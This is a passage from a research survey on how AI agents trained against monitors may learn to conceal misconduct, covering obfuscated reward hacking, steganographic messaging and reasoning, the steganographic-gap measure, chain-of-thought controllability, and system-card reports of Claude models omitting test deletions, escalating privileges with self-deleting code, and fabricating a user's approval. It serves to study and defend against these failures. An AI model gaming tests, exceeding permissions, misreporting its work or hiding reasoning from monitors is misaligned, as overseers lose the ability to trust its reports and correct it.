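The best-known experiment on training with a monitor's verdict as part of the reward is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), and it concerns written reasoning instead of memory. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first tested how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. OpenAI was training an advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, and the model had found two general ways to get credit without doing the work. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 per cent of these cases. One that also read the reasoning caught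 95 per cent, although it was built on GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was checking.

A developer with a monitor this good might reasonably want to use it in training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent that had to repair small programs until a set of tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it passed as submitted but failed once they undid the agent's changes to the tests. They could therefore measure this form of cheating without relying on the monitor.

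The first agent earned its reward just by passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, and it wrote about its intentions so openly that a monitor reading only its reasoning caught nearly all the cheating. The second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first agent, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Its reasoning described sensible ways to repair the program before the agent changed a test, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero.

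The second agent's reward simplifies the incentive model. An open cheat scores 0, the same as a failed attempt. An honest attempt scores s on average, where s is the agent's chance of solving the task honestly. If cheating always passes the tests, a hidden cheat scores 1 − q on average, where q is the chance that the monitor catches it. When q is close to zero, a hidden cheat scores higher than an honest attempt unless the agent is almost certain to solve the task honestly. The incentive to hide is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks.

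The order of events also fits the model. Early in training, the penalty led to more genuine solutions and no extra cheating. Hidden cheating then increased, which was clear when the researchers used the monitor to filter attempts. They let each agent make up to 32 attempts at a task and took the first one the monitor accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose rapidly in the accepted attempts of the agent trained against the monitor, but stayed at the same low level in those of the agent trained without the penalty. The drawback of filtering was that, midway through training, this second agent cheated so openly that it often failed to produce any acceptable attempt.

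The monitor in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating could succeed only because the monitor didn't see the agent's actions, which would have revealed the edited tests. A monitor that saw both would correspond to the full-log column of the table above, but they didn't train an agent against one.

They also warn that a weaker pressure could make training slowly favour cheating that the monitor misses, even with no penalty in the reward. OpenAI's staff used the monitor's flags to decide which faults in the training tasks to fix first, so missed cheating was less likely to lead to a repair. They had found no evidence of this effect when they wrote.

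One possible remedy is to stop penalising cheating when a monitor finds it, so that hiding it brings the model no advantage. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine what the model learns from flagged runs to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. Deleting them could remove both the flagged cheating and cheating that the monitor could not detect. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, and studied cheating on tasks rather than gaps in an agent's memory.

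### When a penalty conflicts with the task

Earlier experiments gave inconsistent results, and in some of them the models kept writing readable reasoning despite pressure not to. A framework that researchers proposed in 2026 offers an explanation. It divides the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning. The output reward shapes the computation that the model carries out, while the text reward shapes only the words. The effect on monitoring depends on how the two fit together:

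- **In conflict:** No text that scores well can describe the computation that the output reward requires. A penalty for writing about cheating is in conflict with the output reward if cheating is the way to pass the tests.
- **Orthogonal:** Some text can satisfy both. A model rewarded for writing its reasoning in capital letters can still state, in capitals, that it is going to cheat.
- **Aligned:** Text that scores well also leads to better outputs. For example, a penalty for faulty steps in an argument encourages the model to reason correctly.

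The framework predicts that monitoring will get worse only when the two parts are in conflict. The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, the model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state. Under a strict length penalty, it began to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. In the other, it had to plant a hidden weakness in a program while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. On both tasks, the monitor's performance collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards.

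In the coin-flip task, a limit on length was enough to make the model's text hard to read, even though the task contained no misconduct and nobody penalised the model for being understood. *SuffiCE* penalises long summaries, and this penalty could favour private shorthand in the same way if an agent needs more information than fits into readable sentences.

For the accounts agent, a monitor's penalty conflicts with the task reward only because the task reward gives credit for unapproved payments. Without that credit, the agent could earn the task reward and avoid the penalty by waiting for approval and recording it, so the conflict would disappear even if the monitor remained imperfect.

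The researchers also found that models were slow to learn under conflicting rewards, probably because they start with a strong tendency to write down their reasoning. This tendency may do less to keep an agent from learning to omit evidence from its memory. A model that stops writing down its reasoning must find another way to do that reasoning, but an agent that drops the approval field from a summary only has to leave out a line it no longer needs.

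Training against a monitor can also affect tasks outside the training. Some small models were penalised when their reasoning revealed that they had exploited leaked information, and others only when their final summary revealed it. Both groups also hid the exploitation in their reasoning on new tasks.

### Hiding information that a later step needs

The incentive model predicts that an agent will disguise information it needs if a monitor objects to that information. Researchers working on a training method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) tested such a case. In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar describes an agent that handles loan applications in two steps. It first writes a summary of the application that leaves out the applicant's nationality, then uses the summary to decide whether to grant the loan.

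The researchers arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted whether a loan would be profitable, while the other information predicted it only partly. They rewarded the agent for correct decisions and for neither using nor mentioning nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to use nationality anyway and to hide this. Its summaries described the applicant's finances slightly differently depending on nationality, and the agent acted on the difference in the second step.

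A person reading one summary would have had trouble noticing the pattern. It became visible when the researchers gave the agent two applications that differed only in nationality and compared the summaries.

This is close to compaction, because the second step depends on a summary written in the first step. *CompactionRL* likewise trains an agent's summaries on the final result of the task. If a developer added a penalty for summaries that mention violations, the rewards would have the same structure as in the loan experiment.

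MONA separates the rewards for the two steps. Training scores the summary without counting the profit from the later decision, so the agent has no incentive to pass on the applicant's nationality. The agent also loses some of its incentive to plan ahead, which the developer has to restore by having an overseer approve steps that look useful for the future. Farquhar describes this as a delicate balance with limits.

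Separating the rewards would not stop an agent from dropping evidence. Suppose the accounts agent has already paid invoice 17 without approval, and a monitor scores only the summary that follows. A summary that leaves out the missing approval still scores better than one that mentions it, whatever happens later. To remove that incentive, the monitor would have to compare the summary with the full log and penalise the omission.

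An agent can also learn to hide information when nobody is looking for misconduct. In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler examined CycleGAN, an image system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Training rewarded it for maps that looked real and for restored photographs that matched the originals. The restored photographs contained details, such as features on roofs, that no one could see in the maps. The system had stored these details in the maps as faint variations in colour.

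Real street maps leave out most of what an aerial photograph shows, so the two goals conflicted, as in the loan experiment. The part of the training that checked whether a map looked real was in effect a monitor, and it accepted maps that contained a nearly invisible signal. The researchers discovered the signal because the restored photographs were more accurate than the visible content of the maps should have allowed. An overseer could similarly check whether an agent acts on a fact missing from its summary.

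### Agents that learn what graders want

The examples so far involve habits that training rewarded directly. More generally, an agent might learn to work out what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study's definition of a grader includes a monitor that checks a deployed model.

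A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a well-behaved one when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents, which gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. They used documents rather than a statement in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test. Differences in the two copies' behaviour show how much the model relies on its beliefs about the grader.

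They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

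The later versions also followed the grader more often on trivial matters of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed little during training. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests.

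A reward-seeking agent's concealment would depend on what it believed about its monitor. If the accounts agent believed that a monitor checked approvals and that its verdict mattered, it might leave the missing approval out of its memory on its first day with that monitor, without any practice. It might leave out delivery dates instead if it wrongly believed that the monitor checked those. Højmark and colleagues didn't test what models leave out of their memory, so this argument extends their result to a new behaviour.

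Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from an AI safety course, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A single course project on a different model doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on details of the training.

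The variety of the training may be one of those details. A trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if training is varied enough. By the same logic, an agent trained with different monitors for invoices, code and customer service might learn one general habit of leaving out whatever a monitor would flag, rather than a separate habit for each.

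Researchers are starting to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a numerical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several models and training methods. A developer might use such a framework to find out whether the monitor's penalty or the memory limit was making an agent leave missing approvals out of its summaries more often.

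### Forgetting that both sides want

Training an agent to forget on purpose can have honest uses. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses game theory to study agents that can prove they have forgotten something. Standard game theory assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done, which makes some useful agreements impossible.

The main example is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once the buyer has seen it, there is no need to pay. The seller therefore refuses to show it, and a trade that would have benefited both may never happen. If the seller can trust the buyer's promise to forget the information unless it pays, the trade can go ahead. The accounts agent could use the same arrangement to study a supplier's confidential discount scheme and then forget the terms if the company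 turned the scheme down.

A language model could keep such a promise by inspecting the information in a separate session that ends when the decision is made. The promise would be more credible if the session ran inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which program is running. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware, so the guarantee isn't perfect.

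Forgetting doesn't always benefit everyone. In another example from the same paper, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The shop doesn't know how much the customer values the product, only that every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A shop that remembers the first day can raise its price for a customer who bought, so customers are more reluctant to buy that day, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shop that forgets the customer charges 0.50 each day and earns an average of 0.50 in total. But the customer's average gain, the value of the purchases minus their price, falls from about 0.33 to 0.25.

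In their model, the other players see the agent choose to forget, and the agent remembers making that choice. When an agent conceals evidence, the overseer doesn't know that anything is missing. An overseer could allow agreed forgetting and still detect concealment if the software recorded each deletion and the rule that permitted it. But if the log also kept the deleted text, the buyer could look up the supplier's terms after promising to forget them. Developers who want both confidentiality and complete records will have to decide who, if anyone, can read the deleted text.

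### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train a memory gate against a monitor of the memory it produces. OpenAI penalised written reasoning, and the tests could still be inspected afterwards. The loan experiment penalised a summary, but the agent wrote it at a fixed point in a two-step task and needed the forbidden information for the next step. Neither experiment used a long task in which the agent could discard evidence it no longer needed.

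The existing results don't settle how easily an agent would learn to conceal evidence. Dropping a line takes less skill than disguising it, and ordinary compaction often drops lines by accident, which gives training many examples to reinforce. But the accounts agent might drop the approval field at invoice 25 and not face the monitor until after invoice 40. By then, many other choices could have affected the score, making it hard to tell how much the omission mattered. *RECAP* addresses this problem for ordinary summaries. If the monitor instead checked the memory after every compaction, the agent would get a much clearer signal about which omissions avoid a flag, so more frequent checks could make concealment easier to learn.

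## How well can a model hide its reasoning inside ordinary text?

An agent that drops a fact from its notes could still pass it to its later self through the wording of those notes. Suppose the accounts agent writes a summary that never mentions approvals, but some pattern in the wording reminds it, ten invoices later, to avoid mentioning invoice 17 in its reports. A monitor would see a harmless summary, while the agent would still be acting on its knowledge of the missing approval. Whether this is realistic depends on how well language models can hide information in text and whether they can use that hidden text to reason.

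### Messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning

*Steganographic messaging* means hiding a known piece of information inside ordinary-looking text. A birthday poem does this if the first letters of its lines spell the recipient's name.

*Encoded reasoning* is step-by-step reasoning in a form that looks suspicious and that readers can't follow. For example, a card player might keep score in made-up words, each standing for the new total. Other people could tell that the words were a code but couldn't read the score.

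*Steganographic reasoning* means carrying out a hidden computation inside text that appears to be about something else. The card player would record each new total in what looks like a shopping list, then read it back to work out the next one.

The accounts agent already knows that invoice 17 had no approval, so it needs only steganographic messaging to pass this on. It would need steganographic reasoning to work out a complicated cover-up inside notes that a monitor reads. The argument that long reasoning has to pass through readable text would not hold for a model with that skill.

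### How much training each skill takes

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared the three skills directly. To test steganographic reasoning, they gave a model an ordinary request, such as a real user's question to a chatbot, along with an unrelated puzzle and a rule for recording the puzzle's intermediate results in its answer to the request. The model gave its solution on a final line, which the software removed before a monitor rated the text from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness.

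In the messaging tests, the prompt supplied the values to hide, so the model had nothing to compute. In the encoded reasoning tests, the model had no ordinary request to answer and wrote only the coded steps.

The researchers switched off the models' chain of thought and had them hide the puzzle in their answers instead. Models have little control over their chain of thought, so a failure there might have reflected poor control rather than an inability to reason in hidden text. Using answers also makes the results more relevant to forgetting, because an agent writes its summaries and notes as ordinary output.

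In one puzzle, the model had to compute a running total, keeping only the remainder after division by two or three. In the other, it had to follow a ball hidden under one of five cups through a series of shuffles. A transformer can work out a running remainder for many positions in parallel, so a correct solution doesn't prove that the model used the text it wrote. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a fixed transformer can't follow the ball through a long enough series of shuffles without writing down where it is. The conjecture doesn't establish whether a model can do this silently for the ten shuffles in these tests.

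As controls, each model also solved the puzzles with no written reasoning and with plain, readable reasoning. Hidden text helped only if the model scored higher than it did with no written reasoning. The score with plain reasoning is an upper limit on what hidden text could achieve.

Schulz and colleagues first prompted eight leading models with a rule and two worked examples. Several could send hidden messages accurately without arousing suspicion. Under one rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87 per cent of the values correctly, with an average suspiciousness score of 1.2.

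With steganographic reasoning, the models were either accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both. They usually recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than guessing. The researchers think the models worked out the first few steps silently and then wrote down the results, which would be hiding a message rather than reasoning in the text. On the cup puzzle, no model scored higher with steganographic reasoning than with no reasoning. Only GPT-5.5 improved with encoded reasoning.

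The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. For messaging and steganographic reasoning, the reward depended on accuracy, and text the monitor found highly suspicious earned only a tenth of the usual credit. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps on steganographic reasoning, it recorded only 69 per cent of the values correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

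The rule might have been a poor fit for the model, so the researchers also let the model invent its own. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy on encoded reasoning within 100 steps and 99 per cent on messaging within 140. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning stayed between 54 and 59 per cent from step 100 until training ended at about step 300.

**Supervised training.** The model might have been capable of steganographic reasoning but never have stumbled on it during reinforcement learning. To remove this obstacle, the researchers trained six models on finished answers that already contained the correct hidden values. They counted the training steps each model needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy:

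| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, hidden reasoning | Five cups, messaging | Five cups, hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not learned in 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned in 21,000 | 1,900 | Not learned in 19,000 |
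| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned in 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models learned steganographic reasoning in 6 of the 11 combinations, and learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence because the researchers stopped those runs after only about twice as many steps as messaging had needed. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps.

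The skill could also appear suddenly. Qwen did not get any full sequence of running totals right until step 4,300, and it got fewer than 10 per cent right until about step 9,500. Within roughly 900 more steps, it got over 90 per cent right. A developer who tested for this skill only occasionally could see almost no sign of it for most of training and then miss the rise.

Schulz and colleagues suspect the difficulty comes from how much the model has to do at once. For each piece of text, it must read back the last hidden value, work out the next one and encode it, all while continuing an ordinary answer. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

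These results are reassuring about hidden planning, but less so about hidden notes. Six yes-or-no values are enough to pick out one of 40 invoices, and Qwen learned to send ten. However, the reader in that test received a description of the rule. If the accounts agent made up a rule during its task, compaction could remove the rule, leaving the agent unable to read its own message. Training can avoid this problem by building the rule into the model's weights, as it did in the loan experiment.

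### When the cover text is full of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning was much easier with one kind of request, in which the model had to try many random ways of packing items into a bag with a weight limit, then report the best one. The attempts are supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can use them to carry information without making its answer worse.

With this request, GPT-5.5 kept a running total over 24 steps and gave the correct final value 92 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, it was right 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The model needed only a description of the rule and eight examples. The other eight models lost track before the end.

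Qwen learned the skill on a nine-step version within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded every correct hidden value, which no realistic training would do. Qwen stayed at chance for all 40 steps when the reward depended only on the final value and the monitor's rating. Under the same reward, a related model with 397 billion parameters reached 100 per cent by step 30, and its hidden record of the intermediate values became accurate although nothing rewarded this directly. The prompt still supplied the rule, so the model didn't have to invent a way to hide its work. The monitor rated its text fairly suspicious, at 5.2 on average, though the rating had fallen to about 4 when training stopped.

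Schulz and colleagues warn that real agent transcripts contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, and say that monitors should pay particular attention to them. By the same reasoning, a company could give the accounts agent less room to hide information by requiring a fixed layout for its summaries.

Their tests of the most capable models used only prompting, the weakest of the three methods. They couldn't afford large reinforcement learning runs on leading models and would like those models' developers to try them. The puzzles were also far simpler than a plan to deceive an overseer, so success on them doesn't mean a model could hide such a plan.

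### Checking whether the hidden text does any work

A text can contain a perfect hidden record of a computation that the model did silently, in which case removing the record would not change the model's answer. To test whether a model uses the record, researchers can compare its accuracy when it writes the record with its accuracy when it writes no reasoning, as with the 92 and 46 per cent for GPT-5.5. They can also change one hidden value and see whether the error carries through to the answer.

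Suppose a model adds 2, 2, 1 and 2 in order, writing the remainder after division by three at each step. The correct values are 2, 1, 2 and 1. The researchers change the second value from 1 to 2 and let the model continue. If it reads its own record, it will write 0 and then 2. If it works silently from the original numbers, it will write the correct values, 2 and then 1.

Schulz and colleagues ran this test on eight of the trained models that had learned steganographic reasoning. In the two models trained by reinforcement learning on the packing request, 84 and 71 per cent of the later values followed the error. For Qwen on the ordinary running total, only 2.5 per cent of the later values followed an error at the first value, but 80 to 95 per cent followed an error that came after the fourth. The model could apparently recompute a short sum silently but relied on its text for a longer one.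 The untrained models had also begun to fail after the first few steps.

Some models gave less clear results. After the same training on the running total, Inkling-Small mostly followed the error, while Nemotron-3-Super more often returned to the correct values. Changing a value also puts a model in a situation it never encountered in training. Schulz and colleagues describe their evidence that the models reasoned through the hidden text as good but not conclusive.

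Comparing hidden reasoning with no reasoning can mislead if the two prompts differ in other ways. In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 followed a series of movements slightly better when told to hide its reasoning, with 75.6 per cent correct against 72.1 per cent. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two improved, by 12.1 and 8.5 percentage points.

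But the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the puzzle again, and the comparison prompt didn't. Adding only this explanation to the comparison prompt raised the scores of six of the seven models by 3.6 to 8.3 points, so most of the apparent benefit came from a clearer description of the puzzle.

The two models kept a smaller advantage of about four or five points, which held up in a larger test. Yet the hidden values in their text were no more accurate than chance, and answers with more accurate hidden values were no more likely to be correct. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that trying to encode each step makes a model go through the puzzle more methodically, even though it encodes nothing.

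Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the method of changing a value on a model that had learned to avoid a word filter. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to follow a series of coin flips. The reward was the score for the correct answer minus a penalty for using banned words such as "Heads" and "Tails" in the reasoning. In the successful runs, the model replaced the banned words with single letters and otherwise reasoned as before.

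The model used the letters to work out its answers. It normally answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly. When the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed result for the first flip, regardless of the true result, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 98 per cent when they supplied the same opening words without a result. In another task, the model learned to replace the names of characters in stories, including names it had never seen during that training.

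Skaf and colleagues called this steganographic because a simple filter couldn't detect the reasoning and the model needed it to reach the answer. It doesn't meet the definition in the later study by Schulz and colleagues, who point out that the model avoided the flagged words but its reasoning remained legible and wasn't disguised as text about something else. The 2025 result is better evidence that word filters are weak monitors than that models can hide reasoning from a careful reader.

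### Measuring hidden content by who can use it

In all these tests, either a monitor judges whether a text looks suspicious or the researchers use a rule they already know. An overseer who suspects a real agent has no such rule. Older methods for detecting steganography compare a message with samples of innocent text, but this is circular for a model's reasoning, because the overseer would first have to know which samples were innocent. Strange wording isn't reliable evidence either, since it can be a harmless by-product of training.

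Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose measuring what readers can do with a text. If a text has hidden content, it should help a reader who can decode it more than an equally capable reader who can't. For each kind of reader, let U be the best score they can achieve on a chosen task. The gain from the text is

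I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = I(decoder) − I(comparison reader)

Dividing Δ by I(decoder) gives the share of the useful content that the comparison reader can't use. This share is 0 when both readers gain equally and 1 when only the decoder gains.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason about coin flips using four code words. Reading its own reasoning improved the model's accuracy by 0.52. A comparison model that had learned only two of the code words improved by 0.37 when it read the same text, so it missed about 29 per cent of that gain (0.15/0.52). A comparison model that had learned none of the code words missed 92 per cent.

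To test the accounts agent's summary, an overseer could ask the agent and a trusted model which invoices had problems, both with and without the summary. If the summary helped the agent much more than the trusted model, the summary would probably contain something the trusted model couldn't read. The overseer would have to use fresh copies of the agent, because a copy that still remembered the missing approval wouldn't need the summary.

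The result depends on the comparison reader. When Anwar and colleagues used a weaker model, the gap was sometimes negative, because the weaker model had more to gain from reading ordinary reasoning. In another test, models from the same family as the suspected model could partly read its cipher. Giving the comparison model more time to think also reduced the gap, because the model sometimes worked out the code words.

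The choice of task matters as much. One experiment used a simple cipher that changed letters but not numbers. The gap was near zero when readers had to solve a mathematics problem, because they needed only the numbers, but it was large when they had to detect whether the text mentioned being in a test. An overseer who asked the accounts agent about payment totals could likewise miss a hidden message about approvals.

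The measure also doesn't count information as hidden if the comparison reader can use it. Anwar and colleagues recreated the loan experiment, training a model to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality and more positive ones for the other. The trained model and an ordinary one both scored 88 per cent when predicting the loan decision from the summary, so there was no positive gap. Neither gained anything from the summary when predicting the applicant's nationality. A person skimming the summaries might still miss the pattern, so a text with a zero gap may still conceal information from human readers.

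Finally, the hidden content has to affect behaviour during the test. If the accounts agent hid a reminder about invoice 17 to use in a supplier dispute next month, a test that ended today would show no gap.

The measure can also help remove hidden content. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coded reasoning to shrink the gap without changing the original model's answers. The rewrites helped the comparison model much more than the coded reasoning had, and nearly eliminated the gap. A company might be able to train a similar model to rewrite an agent's summaries before the agent continues from them, though nobody has tested this on summaries from compaction.

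### How much control models have over their chain of thought

A model that could hide reasoning in an answer might still be unable to do so in its chain of thought. OpenAI measured how well models can control their chain of thought, using more than 13,000 tasks that each combine a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model might have to solve a science problem without using a certain keyword in its chain of thought, or write all its reasoning in lower case.

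Among 13 reasoning models, none of the leading ones followed these instructions more than 15.4 per cent of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1 per cent. The models usually understood the instructions. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the benefit levelled off. Longer reasoning reduced control, as did reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten during training. When OpenAI told models that someone was monitoring them, their control increased slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised scores, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

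Following an instruction about lower-case letters is only a rough stand-in for hiding misconduct. A model may control some features of its reasoning better than others, and the tests cover only a few. OpenAI concludes that this kind of control is unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present, but it doesn't know why the scores are low or whether they will stay low. It publishes the scores with each new leading model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

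These scores are weak evidence about an agent's memory notes. Schulz and colleagues' messaging results show that models can follow detailed rules about the form of their ordinary output, which includes the summaries they write as notes. A monitor therefore has less reason to trust an agent's notes than its chain of thought.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test for encoded content in the chain of thought. Anthropic took 9,000 mathematics transcripts from the model's training, then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a different model's paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing should remove most information hidden in the choice of words or punctuation, so if the model had relied on such information, the copy trained on the originals should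 have done better.

The two copies performed very similarly on mathematics problems. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model that had already gone through most of its reinforcement learning. They also included no tool use, so the test didn't cover agentic work.

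Anwar and colleagues question how much this method can show. Some hidden messages survive paraphrasing, so both copies would benefit from them. The base model might also fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples, and then neither copy would benefit. A paraphrase that left out useful steps could create a difference even if the original contained nothing hidden. The similar scores are some evidence against a large amount of encoded reasoning, but they can't rule it out.

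Anthropic has also run a test like OpenAI's, using three sets of difficult questions, to measure how well its models control their reasoning text. The results appear in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 controlled its chain of thought better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. These results date from September, before *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced upgraded versions in November.

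A model can also avoid having to hide its reasoning by writing very little of it. Anthropic gave its models an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told them to complete both without a monitor noticing. On one set of tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16 to 17 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25 per cent when it couldn't. Its success rate barely changed when Anthropic switched reasoning off or set it to the maximum, and even at the maximum the model wrote very little reasoning.

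The same pattern appeared in a second set of tasks on real Linux computers. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 22 per cent of attempts with its reasoning switched off and 13 per cent with it on, the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released. Much of this success was due to Anthropic's use of an automated search to find the prompts that worked best.

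## Have agents been caught concealing what they did?

Anthropic instructed its models to avoid detection in those side-task tests, but it has also caught models hiding things without being asked. The system cards it published between April and September 2026 describe what the models hid, how staff found it and roughly how often it happened. These are one developer's accounts of its own models, so they can't show whether Claude models conceal more or less than those of OpenAI or Google.

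The cases take three forms: leaving something out of a report, changing a record, and acting on reasoning that never appears in the text.

### Leaving something out of a report

In one internal coding session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to estimate a number without reading certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error it reported, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

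A monitor could have caught this by reading the chain of thought. Anthropic also examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular concept. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features linked to avoiding suspicion when the model widened the range.

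In a second case, from training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then correctly reported that all five target tests passed, but didn't mention the deletion.

Anthropic has since tested for omissions directly. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, it set coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in an earlier version of the program. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so significantly more often, while the differences from three other recent models could have been due to chance. The rate is weak evidence of concealment, because a programmer who found an existing fix might also see no reason to mention it.

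A test in the June card for Claude Mythos 5 is more informative. Models solved problems using Anthropic's internal data, where the answers could easily leak, and some instructions ruled out tools that would expose them. Anthropic varied the prompt and looked only at runs in which the model had seen leaked information. When the prompt described the use of such information as "cheating", every Claude model tested became less likely to mention it in the final explanation. Even when prompted to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of runs. But when asked in a follow-up message, the models admitted what they had seen in the vast majority of cases.

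### Changing a record

In another internal session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, designed that code to disable itself afterwards, and took steps to keep its edits out of the project's change history. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason for the clean-up, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. But the output of the activation verbaliser, which translates the model's internal activity into text, included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step.

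Mythos 5 later wrote a similar self-deleting workaround when it lacked permission to edit some files, but it labelled the workaround in the code and explained it to the user in its final message. Anthropic found other self-deleting workarounds by Mythos 5, but none that the model had hidden from the user. So an overseer who sees that an agent has removed its own traces still needs to check what it told the user.

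Some models added false information to a record:

- During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The line had no other function.
- An early version of Mythos Preview had permission only to read information, but it tried to post a comment on a website for programmers. It attached a note stating that the command was only a trial run. When the software blocked the command, the model claimed it had been an accident.
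- Claude Fable 5.1 wanted to delete a computing job to free resources, and a safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a quotation in which the user gave permission, but the user had never written it.

The last case is the closest to the invoice example. It is as if the accounts agent had itself filled in the empty approval field on invoice 17. Even an auditor with the invoice might then see nothing wrong. Anthropic could identify the false quotation because its monitoring could check it against the whole conversation.

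### Reasoning that stays unwritten

When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, it wrote reasons for the deletion but never mentioned grading. The verbaliser's descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens. One described a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

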